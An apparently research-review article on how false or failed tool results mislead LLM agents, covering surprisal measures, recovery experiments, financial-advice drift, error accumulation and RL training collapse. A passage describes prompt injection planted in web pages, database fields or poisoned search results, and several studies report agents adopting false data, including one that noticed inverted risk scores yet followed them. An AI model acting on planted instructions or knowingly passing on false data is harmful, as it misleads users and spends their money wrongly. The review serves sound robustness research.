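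These totals can't include every change. After an error, the paper reports 12 changes at the first later call and 17 at the second, which add up to 29, more than the total of 28. Xu and colleagues may have counted only changes away from the reference action. The 15 changes after a false status could also come from fewer than 15 tasks, since one task can contribute at several calls. The contrast between 16 and zero is still large, but it comes from a small number of conversations.

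A shift to a write tool can be a reasonable response to a false record, and the counts don't show how often the context contained enough evidence to recognise that the record was false.

The false identifier barely affected the choice of tool, but it could still do harm. The 17 actions are tool names without arguments. If the agent copied the false identifier into a refund request, the refund might go to the wrong account, while the probability of calling the refund tool would stay the same. To detect this, a researcher would have to measure the probabilities of the arguments too.

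### Later tool results

Xu and colleagues continued each replay for up to three more calls. The four versions differed only in the result of the one lookup, so the later results, and therefore S₀, were identical in all four. Any remaining change in G came from the altered text earlier in the context.

| Call after the altered lookup | Median change in G after an error message (nats per token) | Cases where G rose |
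|---|---|---|
| First | +0.085 | 51 of 51 |
| Second | +0.028 | 32 of 41 |
| Third | +0.008 | 14 of 19 |

The number of cases shrinks because not every task has that many calls, but the effect also faded in the 19 tasks that did. Neither kind of false value consistently affected later results. The median change at the first later call was −0.0002 nats for the false status and −0.0004 nats for the false identifier.

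The effect of the error message may simply come from missing information. An order record contains item numbers, addresses and payment details, and later results often repeat them. When an error message replaces the record, these details first appear in the later results, so the model gives them lower probabilities. The false records kept every detail but one. Missing information would also explain why the effect fades, since each new result supplies some of it. Replacing the record with a harmless notice, such as "lookup still running", would help to test this explanation.

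The most likely action also differed from the reference action more often at later calls. At the second call after the error message, it moved away from the reference action in 14 tasks and towards it in three. After a false status, it moved away in ten and towards it in one. But the replay continued as if the agent had read the true record, so an agent that sensibly wanted to repeat the lookup after an error message would count as having moved away. Even with the true record, the reference action was no longer the model's first choice in a third to a half of cases by the second later call.

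### What this means for the retail transcript

Three faults in James Li's record illustrate what each measure can miss.

If the lookup returns an error message, S₀ rises and the agent will probably try again, as it should. Both measures work in this case.

If the agent has already opened James Li's customer profile, G should rise when the record contains someone else's payment identifier. If the agent confirmed his identity without opening the profile, the context contains nothing to compare the identifier with, so the record will look normal. His request to change the chair's colour leads to the same next step in either case, so the action probabilities are unlikely to help.

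A fault that changes the status from "processed" to "pending" may even move G in the wrong direction. In the earlier invented example, the model gave "pending" a high probability, so the true status had a surprisal of 2.3 nats, while the false one would have only 0.11. If the schema alone makes both equally likely, the fault lowers G by about 0.005 nats per token in a 400-token record. A detector that looks for surprising records would therefore give the true record the higher score. Xu and colleagues excluded tasks where the true record conflicted with the customer's beliefs, so their counts don't cover this situation.

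A false "pending" status would shift the agent's action probabilities strongly towards modifying the order, but a correct one would shift them in the same way. The probabilities depend on the contents of the order record, and the agent has no accurate copy to compare it with.

Every count in the study compares a faulty result with the true result in the same conversation, but a live agent receives only one of them and can't make that comparison. In the invented example with the identifier, G rises from −0.54 to −0.48. A true record in another conversation could easily have a G of −0.48 or higher if less of its content had come up before. A detector would need a threshold, and the study reports no false-alarm rate for one.

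Xu and colleagues also predict that some misleading results, such as a plausible note about returns that no other tool can confirm, would not show up in either measure. They did not test this. Their evidence comes from one small model, one kind of shop, one point in each conversation and simple template-based faults. Because the agent never acted on its own predictions, the study can't show whether any task would have ended differently.

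### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger model, but other studies have tested related signals. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, looked at what agents wrote after a fault. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on tasks such as managing files or booking travel. Each faulty run contained one fault, which was sometimes an error returned by the tool and sometimes a well-formed result with a wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%. A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

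| Result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Successful call with no fault | 26.8% |

The surprisals show a similar gap between errors and wrong values. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also reports that almost all the variation in its results depended on whether the tool signalled its failure. Kraishan's last row provides the comparison that Xu and colleagues lack. If one result in 100 contained a wrong value and these rates held, only about 2% of the agents' reports of a problem would concern a wrong value. The method counts only what agents wrote, so an agent that became suspicious but said nothing would be counted as not noticing.

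A model can accept a false tool result even when a classifier can detect the error from the model's internal activations. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a Python tool, and sometimes falsified the tool's output. They recorded activations just after the first tool result, before the model wrote anything more, and trained a linear classifier to separate correct results from false ones. They included only runs in which the model accepted the tool's value. The classifier's AUC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B.

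Arithmetic is a favourable case because these models could solve 66 to 85% of the problems without the tool, which gave them an answer to compare with the result. An agent can't work out the status of James Li's order by reasoning. The classifier may also have detected how the values were falsified, since half of the changes reversed the sign.

Classifiers that predict tool errors from a model's activations may not work in conditions they were not trained on. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained classifiers on activations from ordinary runs to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be wrong. With Qwen2.5-14B, the AUC was 0.695 in ordinary runs but 0.431, worse than guessing, in an attack condition called system override. The entropy of the tokens in the tool call was a more consistent predictor,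 with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.82 across four conditions and three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

This entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about its call, not whether the preceding result was true. It was about as useful in ordinary runs (0.72 to 0.80) as when the attack targeted the tools (0.73 to 0.80). If an agent read a false "pending" and confidently modified the order, the entropy would be low and give no warning. The comparison also leaves out 311 cases in which the agent should have called a tool but didn't, since those cases had no call tokens to measure.

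Averages over whole conversations do worse than measures taken when a tool result arrives. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to predict failure on the retail tasks of τ²-bench from the average entropy of everything the agent wrote. The AUC was 0.58 for GPT-4.1 and 0.47 for Kimi-K2.5, both close to chance. Tasks can fail for many reasons besides a faulty tool result, so this doesn't directly test the measures taken when a result arrives. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) also tracks entropy over whole trajectories and cautions that it gives limited insight into causes.

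Testing the largest models is difficult because many providers don't release the necessary probabilities. *Last Step Matters* (2026) covers only models with public weights for this reason. Calculating G requires more access than measuring entropy in the agent's own output, since the model has to score text it did not write.

The surprisals may also depend on the model's training. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, training a model only on the commands in terminal sessions made it worse at predicting the terminal's output. A threshold for G that worked before such training might therefore fail afterwards, even on the same tool results.

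## How far does a bad tool result carry through to the outcome?

Suppose a database fault shows James Li's order as "pending", and the agent decides to change the order to a red chair. The shop's system might refuse the change because the order has already been processed. The agent might happen to reread the order before acting and see the true status. Or the change might go through, and the customer would expect a red chair that never arrives. The false record shifts the agent's next action in all three cases, but only the last ends badly. To find out how often that happens, researchers alter a tool result and let the agent finish the task.

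### One false result, followed by honest ones

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. They produced 3,175 such runs, using three models and six kinds of alteration. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged.

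In most of these recoveries, the agent got the answer right without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. This happened in 54.8% of runs. Agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually did not notice a wrong fact in fluent text. Recovery depended most on the choice of model, with rates of 94 to 98% for gpt-4.1 and 71 to 78% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

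An agent that recovered silently may have doubted the false result, found the true fact in a later search, or known the answer from its training. Only doubt would protect James Li, because his order status is not in any training data and the agent may have no reason to look it up twice. Some of the 12.5% that failed would probably have failed with the true result too, since an agent can solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next.

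A tool result can affect the answer without containing it. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) describe a question about the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searched for her name and found the party. To see how common this is, they ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, deleted one document at a time from what it had read, and replayed the rest of the run. They scored each deletion by its effect on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

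About 36% of the 23,322 documents helped the run even though they did not improve the answer of a model that saw only that document and the question. Across all documents, the two kinds of usefulness were almost uncorrelated (−0.026). However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted a document as helpful if its net benefit was above zero, and deleting even an irrelevant document can change a run slightly, so some of the 36% would pass that threshold by chance. The result still suggests that checking only the tool results that bear directly on the user's question can miss errors that matter, since a wrong name in the first passage would have led the agent to search for the wrong person.

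### When the agent already had the right answer

Yang and colleagues, who also trained the classifier on activations after false Python results, gave agents corrupted results from three tools and counted how often the false value appeared in the final answer. The last row includes only questions that the model answered correctly without a tool, so it measures how often the model gave the false value when it already knew the right answer.

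| | Search | Sub-agent (another model the agent consults) | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder corruption, all questions | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Unrelated answer or large numerical error, all questions | 12.6% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| Milder corruption, questions the model could answer alone | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

Knowing the answer lowered these rates only a little. The more blatant corruption reduced adoption sharply for search but much less for the other tools.

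Whether an agent should adopt a tool's answers depends on how often the tool is right. Suppose a model answers 90% of one kind of question correctly on its own, and its search tool is right 80% of the time. Always following the tool would lower the model's accuracy to 80%. If the tool were right 97% of the time, following it would be better, even though the agent would still adopt nearly every false result. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that the harm was concentrated in the first situation, where the model's own answer was better supported than the tool's was expected to be. The same readiness to revise also corrected weakly supported answers, so making an agent less willing to revise its answers in general would lose those gains.

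*ToolGate* (2026) measured the immediate effect in agents that answer questions about images. The researchers made the agent commit to an answer just before and after each tool call. In 309 cases, the agent's answer was right before the call and the tool returned something wrong. The answer became wrong in 43 of those cases (13.9%). These were the tool's ordinary mistakes, and the agent still had the image to check them against. Another model judged which tool outputs were wrong, so the percentage depends on that model's accuracy.

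Agents sometimes make the opposite error and trust observations too little. Wang, Leong and colleagues use the term "belief inertia" for this error in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, where agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings kept their prior beliefs despite explicit observations that contradicted them. Agents may therefore trust tools too much in one setting and too little in another, and an average rate of trust would hide both errors.

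### False data at every turn

In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) studied financial advice, where the outcome was much worse. They replayed real dialogues between investors and an adviser, with a language-model agent in the adviser's place. There were ten users with 23 turns each. At every turn, the agent looked up market data and news on ten stocks, then recommended three to five. Each stock had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative).

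Each user had two sessions with the same user messages, one with true data and one with data altered to include misleading risk scores and biased headlines. Wu and colleagues scored the recommendations with NDCG and a penalised version of it. NDCG measures agreement with a reference ranking, giving most weight to the top places, and has a maximum of 1. The penalised version also subtracts for stocks that are too risky for the user.

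| Model | Ranking score, true → altered data | Penalised score, true → altered data | Turns with an unsuitable stock, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 → 0.632 | 0.278 → 0.272 | 65% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 → 0.673 | 0.505 → 0.298 | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 → 0.700 | 0.384 → 0.305 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 → 0.707 | 0.383 → 0.218 | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 → 0.727 | 0.443 → 0.333 | 88% |
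| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 → 0.722 | 0.508 → 0.335 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 → 0.723 | 0.467 → 0.290 | 93% |

The penalised score fell substantially for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, but the ranking score hardly changed, and for four of the seven models it was slightly higher with the altered data. Someone who monitored only the ranking score would conclude that the altered data had done little harm. A later version of the work, *Sell Me This Stock*, covers eight models and reports unsuitable stocks in 65 to 99% of turns.

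These percentages overstate the effect of the false data, because the agents also recommended unsuitable stocks in 46 to 78% of turns when the data were true. A turn counts as unsuitable if any recommended stock exceeds the user's stated risk limit, which happens easily with only ten stocks to choose from. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also report that a measure weighted by severity rose by 0.13 to 0.48 for every model, from levels with true data that must have been around 1. The false data clearly made the advice worse, but most of the unsuitable turns would probably have occurred anyway.

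A similar caution applies to Wu and colleagues' evidence on biased headlines. They measured drift as the difference between a user's two sets of recommendations. With all the alterations in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted by an average of 0.384. With altered headlines and true numbers, the drift was 0.176, which they count as a significant effect. But when they ran clean sessions twice on the models they accessed through an online service, including Claude, the two runs differed by 0.174 to 0.230. The headlines may therefore have had no effect beyond the usual variation between runs.

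Wu and colleagues found that the agents never explicitly doubted the tools' reliability in 1,563 turns with altered data. Of the risk scores the agents cited for stocks they recommended only in the altered session, 80% were false. Claude noticed in about 5 of 230 turns that the scores looked inverted, but it followed them anyway. *Sell Me This Stock* added a check of the data against the model's own knowledge. On a leading model, the check flagged false data in 99 to 100% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable overall.

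### Why the two pictures differ

An agent in one experiment recovered from 87.5% of false results, while an agent in another recommended unsuitable products in up to 93% of turns. These rates are hard to compare because the experiments differ in almost every respect that affects recovery.

| | *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| False data | One result per run | Every turn |
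| Later lookups | True | Also false |
| Starting point | Runs that had succeeded | Every turn, including those where the advice was already unsuitable |
| Counted as a failure | Wrong final answer | At least one unsuitable stock |
| Other sources of the truth | Later searches, and often the model's memory | Only the model's general knowledge of the companies |

The most important difference is probably what the agent could look up afterwards. In the HotpotQA runs, every later search could turn up the correct information, but in the financial dialogues, each new lookup returned the same false information, so even an agent that checked the data again would have found it confirmed.

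One test by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. The agent kept notes about the user from turn to turn, so earlier false data could influence later advice through the notes. Using Claude, the researchers tested the effect of the notes separately from that of the current turn's data. With false data but clean notes, the agent recommended an unsuitable stock in 94.8% of turns, about as often as under the full attack. With notes from the altered session but true current data, the drift was 0.186, again within the range of ordinary variation. So the recommendations seem to have mostly returned to normal once the tools gave true data, as the answers did in HotpotQA.

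How fully agents appear to recover also depends on the outcome measured. If Wu and colleagues had reported only the ranking score, their agents would have appeared to recover almost completely. The HotpotQA researchers counted 87.5% of runs as recoveries, but they would have counted about a third if they had required the agent to point out the false evidence.

The question-answering and stock-recommendation experiments did not let the agent change anything outside the conversation, so the next true lookup could correct a mistake. In the retail example, if the agent modified the order after a false "pending" and the database accepted the change, the next lookup would correctly show a red chair, which would confirm the error. The HotpotQA recovery rate is therefore probably too optimistic for an agent that writes to a database, sends messages or spends money.

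### Many kinds of fault

*AgentNoiseBench* covers more tasks and more models. It adds disturbances to τ²-bench, to VitaBench, another test of multi-turn tasks, and to two sets of search questions. Some disturbances change the user's messages, for example by adding contradictory instructions, and others change tool results, through failed calls, missing data or wrong facts. A language model wrote the disturbances. The researchers tuned its instructions to lower the performance of an agent running on OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while keeping every task solvable, then used the same instructions for all 24 models.

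Scores fell by 20.8% on average across faulty tool results and disturbed user messages. On τ²-bench, faulty tool results lowered the average model's score by about 35%, compared with 11% for disturbed user messages. With faulty tool results, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.61, and GPT-4.1's from 0.56 to 0.30.

Because the disturbances were designed to be harmful, these losses don't estimate how much everyday faults would hurt an agent's performance. The scoring may also exaggerate the losses. *AgentNoiseBench* proposes to count a task as solved only if the outcome is correct and no step deviates because of the disturbance. Runs without a disturbance can't fail the second condition, so if the reported scores include it, part of the drop comes from runs that reached the right outcome despite a deviation.

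The researchers' scores for faulty tool results on τ²-bench don't support their conclusion that models that reason before acting are generally less robust than models that don't. They suggest that reasoning models treat faulty text as meaningful and build an argument around it. But of the eight models listed both with and without reasoning, six lost a smaller share of their score when they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, lost 22% with reasoning and 32% without.

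To see how the disturbances affected uncertainty, the researchers sampled 50 trajectories from six scenarios and measured the model's entropy at each step.

| Condition | Entropy over the course of the task |
|---|---|
| No disturbance | Falls as the agent works towards a solution |
| Disturbed user messages | Very high at the first step |
| Faulty tool results | Relatively high from the middle of the task to the end |

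The last row suggests that faulty results can have an effect beyond the first few tokens after they arrive. However, disturbed runs may get stuck on harder steps, so the curves may not compare the same decisions.

For most models, faults did the most harm in the middle of a task. The researchers suggest that agents are cautious at the start and have few choices left at the end, while in the middle they readily absorb new information into a firm plan. The pattern could also arise because the decisive lookup happens mid-task. In a retail task, for example, the agent first confirms the customer's identity, then reads the order, and finally writes a closing message, so a fault in the middle is the most likely to affect the order record.

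### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built ToolBench-X, a test of 1,106 tasks that can be solved with working tools. They introduced one of five kinds of fault into each task and tested twelve models. Every fault has a known remedy, such as retrying, using another tool or comparing sources. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 45.3%.

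| Fault | What goes wrong | GPT-5.4 | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | The value is right but arrives in an unexpected format | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer works as documented | 51.8% | 46.8% |
| Execution failure | A correct call times out or crashes | 35.8% | 45.7% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or inconsistent evidence | 35.0% | 46.0% |
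| Invocation error | The agent's inputs are lost or changed on the way to the tool | 28.3% | 35.3% |

Every model had its lowest success rate on tasks with invocation errors. One reason may be that the tool can return a correct result for a request the agent didn't make. If an order number loses its last digit on the way to the database, the agent might receive a genuine record of someone else's order. However, each fault affected a different set of tasks, so some of the differences in success rate may come from the tasks' difficulty.

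The low scores for execution failures are more surprising, because such failures usually produce an explicit error, which agents rarely missed in Kraishan's tests. *AgentNoiseBench* also found failed calls to be the most damaging tool fault, with an average score of 0.31. An agent that notices a failed call must still find another way to get the information, without inventing it.

When tools fail silently, a large part of the problem is that agents don't notice. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested agents on tasks where tools failed without reporting an error. In one condition, a program checked each result and added a warning when it detected a fault. All agents had instructions to inspect unexpected results, but without the warning they completed only 35 of 320 runs (10.9%). With it, they completed 90 (28.1%), so most runs still failed. After a warning, the agent switched to a substitute tool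 in 48.6% of cases and retried the same one in 14.0%. Tian and colleagues similarly found that hints about how to recover helped agents complete many tasks they had failed, while giving the model more computation helped less.

A test of recovery should also measure the harm that recovery attempts cause, such as when an agent abandons a correct plan. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers leave the environment unchanged and give the agent a current, outdated or missing observation. After a set number of actions, they either show it the current state or ask it to reconsider with the information it already has. They compare each recovery attempt with a run that continues from the same state without a recovery attempt. Using this design on James Li's order would separate the benefit of a new lookup from the benefit of thinking again.

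### Results that contain instructions

Someone who can edit a web page or a database field may plant instructions there for any agent that reads it, which is known as prompt injection. A planted instruction written in fluent, ordinary language may have no higher surprisal than the genuine text around it, but it can still greatly shift the agent's action probabilities. Such a shift is unwarranted, because instructions in tool results carry little authority. The agent has to consider whether the instruction's author had the right to give it. Comparing the text with other sources, as one would with a false status, is not enough, because an instruction isn't true or false. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, place the problem in a broader class of attacks through tool outputs, including poisoned search results. They argue that existing evaluations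 test whether agents can use tools correctly, but not whether they are sceptical of what the tools return.

### Do errors accumulate?

A false result could also do harm indirectly, by causing a mistake that makes later mistakes more likely. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for this pattern in about 7,000 runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Nobody altered the tool results. Lee selected the 515 model-task pairs with both successful and failed attempts, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference.

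For each task, Lee defined a usual path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs. He used only runs from other model families so that a model's own successes wouldn't define its standard. He computed the Jaccard similarity between the tools in each run and this set. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. A call to a tool outside the usual path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

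Early departures did not decide the outcome. Successful and failed runs were indistinguishable at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through, and the gap became statistically significant only at 75%. Runs that began with a less common tool succeeded about as often as the others (51.3%). Lee therefore describes failure as gradual, with departures leading to further departures.

Unusual calls may also come in groups for other reasons, though. An agent that decides to use an unusual program may need several of its tools in a row, and an agent whose usual tool has failed may try a series of alternatives. Lee argues that the effect on success is causal because a model's attempts at the same task differ only by chance. That makes the attempts comparable at the start, but something during the run, such as a misread tool result, could still have caused both the unusual calls and the failure. The gap also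 appears late, which fits this explanation because an agent that is already failing is likely to try other tools.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides a more direct test by changing what the model can see of its past. In long sequences of simple steps, models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for much longer when its context kept only the most recent turns. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect, and taking a majority vote among several answers barely helped.

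Shortening the context also removes correct text, and models may do better with a shorter context, so hiding errors may not explain all of the improvement. Replacing the earlier errors with correct answers of the same length would control for this. The remedy also works only if the last few turns contain everything the model needs, which for James Li's agent includes the store policy and the order number.

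Self-conditioning resembles the mistake Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence. A model trained on text by many authors has learned that a page with several errors is likely to contain more. That inference is sound for an unknown author, but a model that applies it to its own text may continue the errors instead of correcting them.

### What the mathematics of accumulation assumes

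Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, try to put a limit on how far errors can accumulate. They give each response a distortion Δ between 0 and 1, which combines the share of missing or wrong facts with the distance in meaning from the correct facts. The total after T tool calls is

D(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

They then ask how far this total can stray from its expected value. The central assumption is that the influence of any response fades. If two runs are identical up to one step and differ at the next, their distortions k steps after the shared part may differ by at most

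α × (βB)^(k−2), for k = 2, 3, 4, …

Here α limits the initial size of the effect, β is the rate at which it fades, and B is the largest number of later queries that one response can directly influence. The product βB must be less than 1. The difference at the first step can be as large as 1. Adding up all the later differences gives the most that one response can change the expected total:

c = 1 + α / (1 − βB)

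A standard inequality for sums of this kind, named after Azuma and Hoeffding, then limits the probability of a large excess:

P(D(T) exceeds its expected value by δ or more) ≤ exp(−δ² / (2Tc²))

With a given probability, the total therefore exceeds its expected value by no more than an amount that grows with the square root of T. The expected total grows roughly in proportion to T, so over a long enough run the total is close to its expected value in relative terms.

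For shorter runs, the limit can be too loose to be useful. With the invented values α = 0.5 and βB = 0.5, c is 2. The excess will then stay below these values with a probability of at least 95%:

| Tool calls | Limit on the excess | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.9 | 20 |
| 100 | 49.0 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 154.8 | 1,000 |

After 20 calls, the limit is higher than the largest total that could occur at all, so it provides no information.

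Each response can add at most 1 to the total error, so the total could never grow exponentially, even without the result that Fan and colleagues say rules this out. It is more useful to know whether the distortion per step rises during a run, and in their experiments with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it stayed about constant. This doesn't contradict the evidence on self-conditioning, because the two studies used different tasks and measured different kinds of error.

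The assumption that influence fades also leaves out some of the most harmful cases. If the agent acts on a false "pending" and the database accepts the change, every later lookup returns the altered order, so the influence of the false result doesn't shrink with each step.

Fan and colleagues recommend returning to an authoritative source about every nine steps, which in their model resets the effect of earlier errors. This should help when the agent misread or forgot something, or when one lookup returned a temporary fault. In the financial dialogues, the agents consulted their source at every turn, but that source was false.

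## Why does inserted text destabilise reinforcement learning?

Inserted text can also destabilise an agent's training. Several groups have reported reinforcement learning runs in which an agent with tools improved, then suddenly lost most of its ability. Tool results are an obvious possible cause, because text-only training doesn't contain them. But tool calls also make trajectories longer, make it harder to tell which decisions caused a failure, and complicate the software that records what the model wrote. Some researchers attribute the collapses to these side effects instead.

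### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

Most of these projects use GRPO, which compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the agent handles James Li's request four times, and only one attempt ends with the correct refusal. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the successful attempt's advantage is +1.73 and each failed attempt's is −0.58. The update makes the model's tokens in the successful attempt more likely and its tokens in the failed ones less likely. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage.

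Tool results need different treatment from the model's own tokens, because the model didn't choose them. If training covered the whole transcript, a successful attempt would make the model more likely to write order records like those the tool returned, and a failed attempt would make it less likely. Developers therefore use loss masking, which multiplies each token's contribution to the training objective by 1 if the model generated it and by 0 if a tool did. The masked record stays in the context, so it still influences every token the model writes after it.

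Sampling trajectories is slow, so the software often makes several updates from the same batch. Xue and colleagues, for example, divided each batch of 512 into updates of 128. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the text. The importance ratio corrects for the difference:

ρ = probability of the token under the current model / probability when the token was sampled

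Clipping keeps the updates small. In Xue and colleagues' settings, a rewarded token stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.28, and a penalised token stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. But nothing limits the ratio of a penalised token that has become more likely since the model sampled it.

### The diagnosis in SimpleTIR

Xue and colleagues attribute the collapse to drift. Improbable tool text leads the model to sample improbable tokens of its own, which make the next turn more random still. During training, the model's improbable tokens produce very large gradients, which are the changes to the model's parameters that an update calls for. Loss masking doesn't prevent this, because it removes only the tool's tokens from the objective.

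In the main comparison, a model trained smoothly when it wrote a single response, with optional code. When the same training used several turns of code and results, gradients spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed. The two settings differ in whether the model reads tool results, but also in trajectory length and in how many decisions share one reward.

In one breakdown, on a problem from the AIME24 competition, the model's code printed its result, about 2.14, as a fraction made of two 16-digit numbers. The model wrote that this seemed overly complex and tried to simplify the geometry. It then ended a turn with neither code nor an answer, and wrote strings of unrelated words. The 32 digits were probably hard to predict, which fits the diagnosis. But the value was also wrong, because the model had misunderstood the problem before it ran any code, so the difficulty of the problem may have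 caused the breakdown.

### What the gradient formula implies

To explain the large gradients, Xue and colleagues derive the size of the gradient at a single token. They take it with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

gradient norm = (m / N) × ρ × g × |A| × √(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

Here m is the loss mask, N is the number of the model's own tokens in the trajectory, and A is the advantage. The factor g is 0 if clipping has zeroed the token's gradient and 1 otherwise. P(c) is the current probability of the sampled token c, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

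The square root comes from the length of the gradient of log P(c) with respect to the logits. The gradient is 1 − P(c) for the sampled token's logit and −P(j) for every other logit. If the sampled token has a probability of 0.9 and one other token has the remaining 0.1, the values are 0.1 and −0.1, and the length is about 0.14. If the sampled token has a probability of 0.01 and two other tokens have 0.9 and 0.09, the values are 0.99, −0.9 and −0.09, and the length is about 1.34, more than nine times as large.

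The ratio can add to this. The table uses invented probabilities for three tokens from a failed attempt. The last token has become ten times more likely since the model sampled it.

| Probability when sampled | Probability at the update | Ratio | Square root | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.34 | 13.4 |

A penalised token can become more likely because the model uses the same parameters to predict every token, so an update based on one attempt changes the probabilities in others. The ratio of a token's new probability to its original probability can't exceed 1 divided by the original, so only improbable tokens can produce a very large ratio. The limit is about 1.11 for a token sampled at a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 for one sampled at 0.001.

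The square root, by contrast, can't exceed √2 (about 1.41), so it can't make gradients explode by itself. It is also largest when the model was confident in a token other than the one sampled, whereas the diagnosis is that tool results make the model less confident. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.01, the square root is about 1.0 whichever one the model samples. A model that became uncertain everywhere would have larger gradients than a confident one, but only up to a limit. Any further growth has to come from the ratio or from the layers below the logits, which the formula leaves out.

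Xue and colleagues' settings also scale down any overall gradient with a norm above 1, so a spike doesn't necessarily produce a huge update. But if the norm jumps to 100, the software divides the whole gradient by 100, and what the model could have learned from the normal attempts in that batch almost disappears.

### Blame for good early turns

The second problem Xue and colleagues identify, after large gradients, is that improbable tokens are more common in later turns, while the penalty for a failed attempt applies to every turn. Suppose the retail agent looks up James Li's order, reads the status correctly and then writes nonsense in its last message. The attempt fails, and the update makes the correct lookup less likely too. If this happens often, the model learns to avoid long interactions and goes back to answering in a single turn.

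SimpleTIR addresses both halves of the problem by leaving out of the update any trajectory that contains a void turn, in which the model produces neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Void turns are rare in successful attempts, so this removes mostly failures.

The base model Qwen2.5-7B reached 50.5% on AIME24 when trained with this filter, compared with 22.1% when trained on text alone. That difference includes the benefits of both the filter and a code interpreter. Every model in the following table had the interpreter, so these scores better isolate the filter's effect. For the unfiltered runs and the alternatives, which were unstable, the table gives the best scores within 1,000 training steps.

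| Training method | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop trajectories with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the tokens with the lowest probabilities | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest importance ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn, but train on the trajectory | 26.1 | 77.3 |

The fixes that failed are better evidence about the cause of the collapse than the one that worked. If improbable tokens and high ratios caused the collapse through their gradients, masking exactly those tokens should have helped a lot, but it hardly did. Xue and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that are hard to tune and to the fact that this kind of masking still leaves early turns blamed for the failure. Stopping at a void turn prevented the nonsense that would have followed, but it also brought little improvement as long as training included the failed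 attempts. These results support the explanation based on blame more than the one based on gradient size.

### How strong the evidence is

Xue and colleagues plot only one trajectory to support the claim that tool text leads a model to generate improbable tokens, and they don't report whether probabilities collapse more often after less probable tool results. Dong, Mao and colleagues measured higher entropy after tool calls, which makes the claim more plausible but doesn't show that the effect grows from turn to turn until the model breaks down.

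The filter's success doesn't show that tool results cause void turns, because the filter would work whatever caused them. A model may stop without an answer because the problem is too hard, because earlier updates have damaged it, or because of a tool result. In all three cases, dropping the attempt protects the training. The filter also doesn't prevent void turns, since the transcript about the circles came from a model trained with it.

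Training can also stay stable without the filter. Bai and colleagues described the same problem a few months earlier, in May 2025. They attribute it to unreliable stop tokens, shifts that build up as tool calls become more frequent, and a fixed limit on the number of calls, which leads the model to settle on a narrow range of behaviour. Their explanation of the shifts is close to the one in SimpleTIR, but they don't measure the shifts. To stabilise training, they match complete code blocks, raise the limit on calls from two to four as training proceeds, mask tool results, and turn off the entropy bonus, a reward for uncertain predictions that many training methods include. They think the bonus makes behaviour more random and so amplifies the noise in tool feedback.

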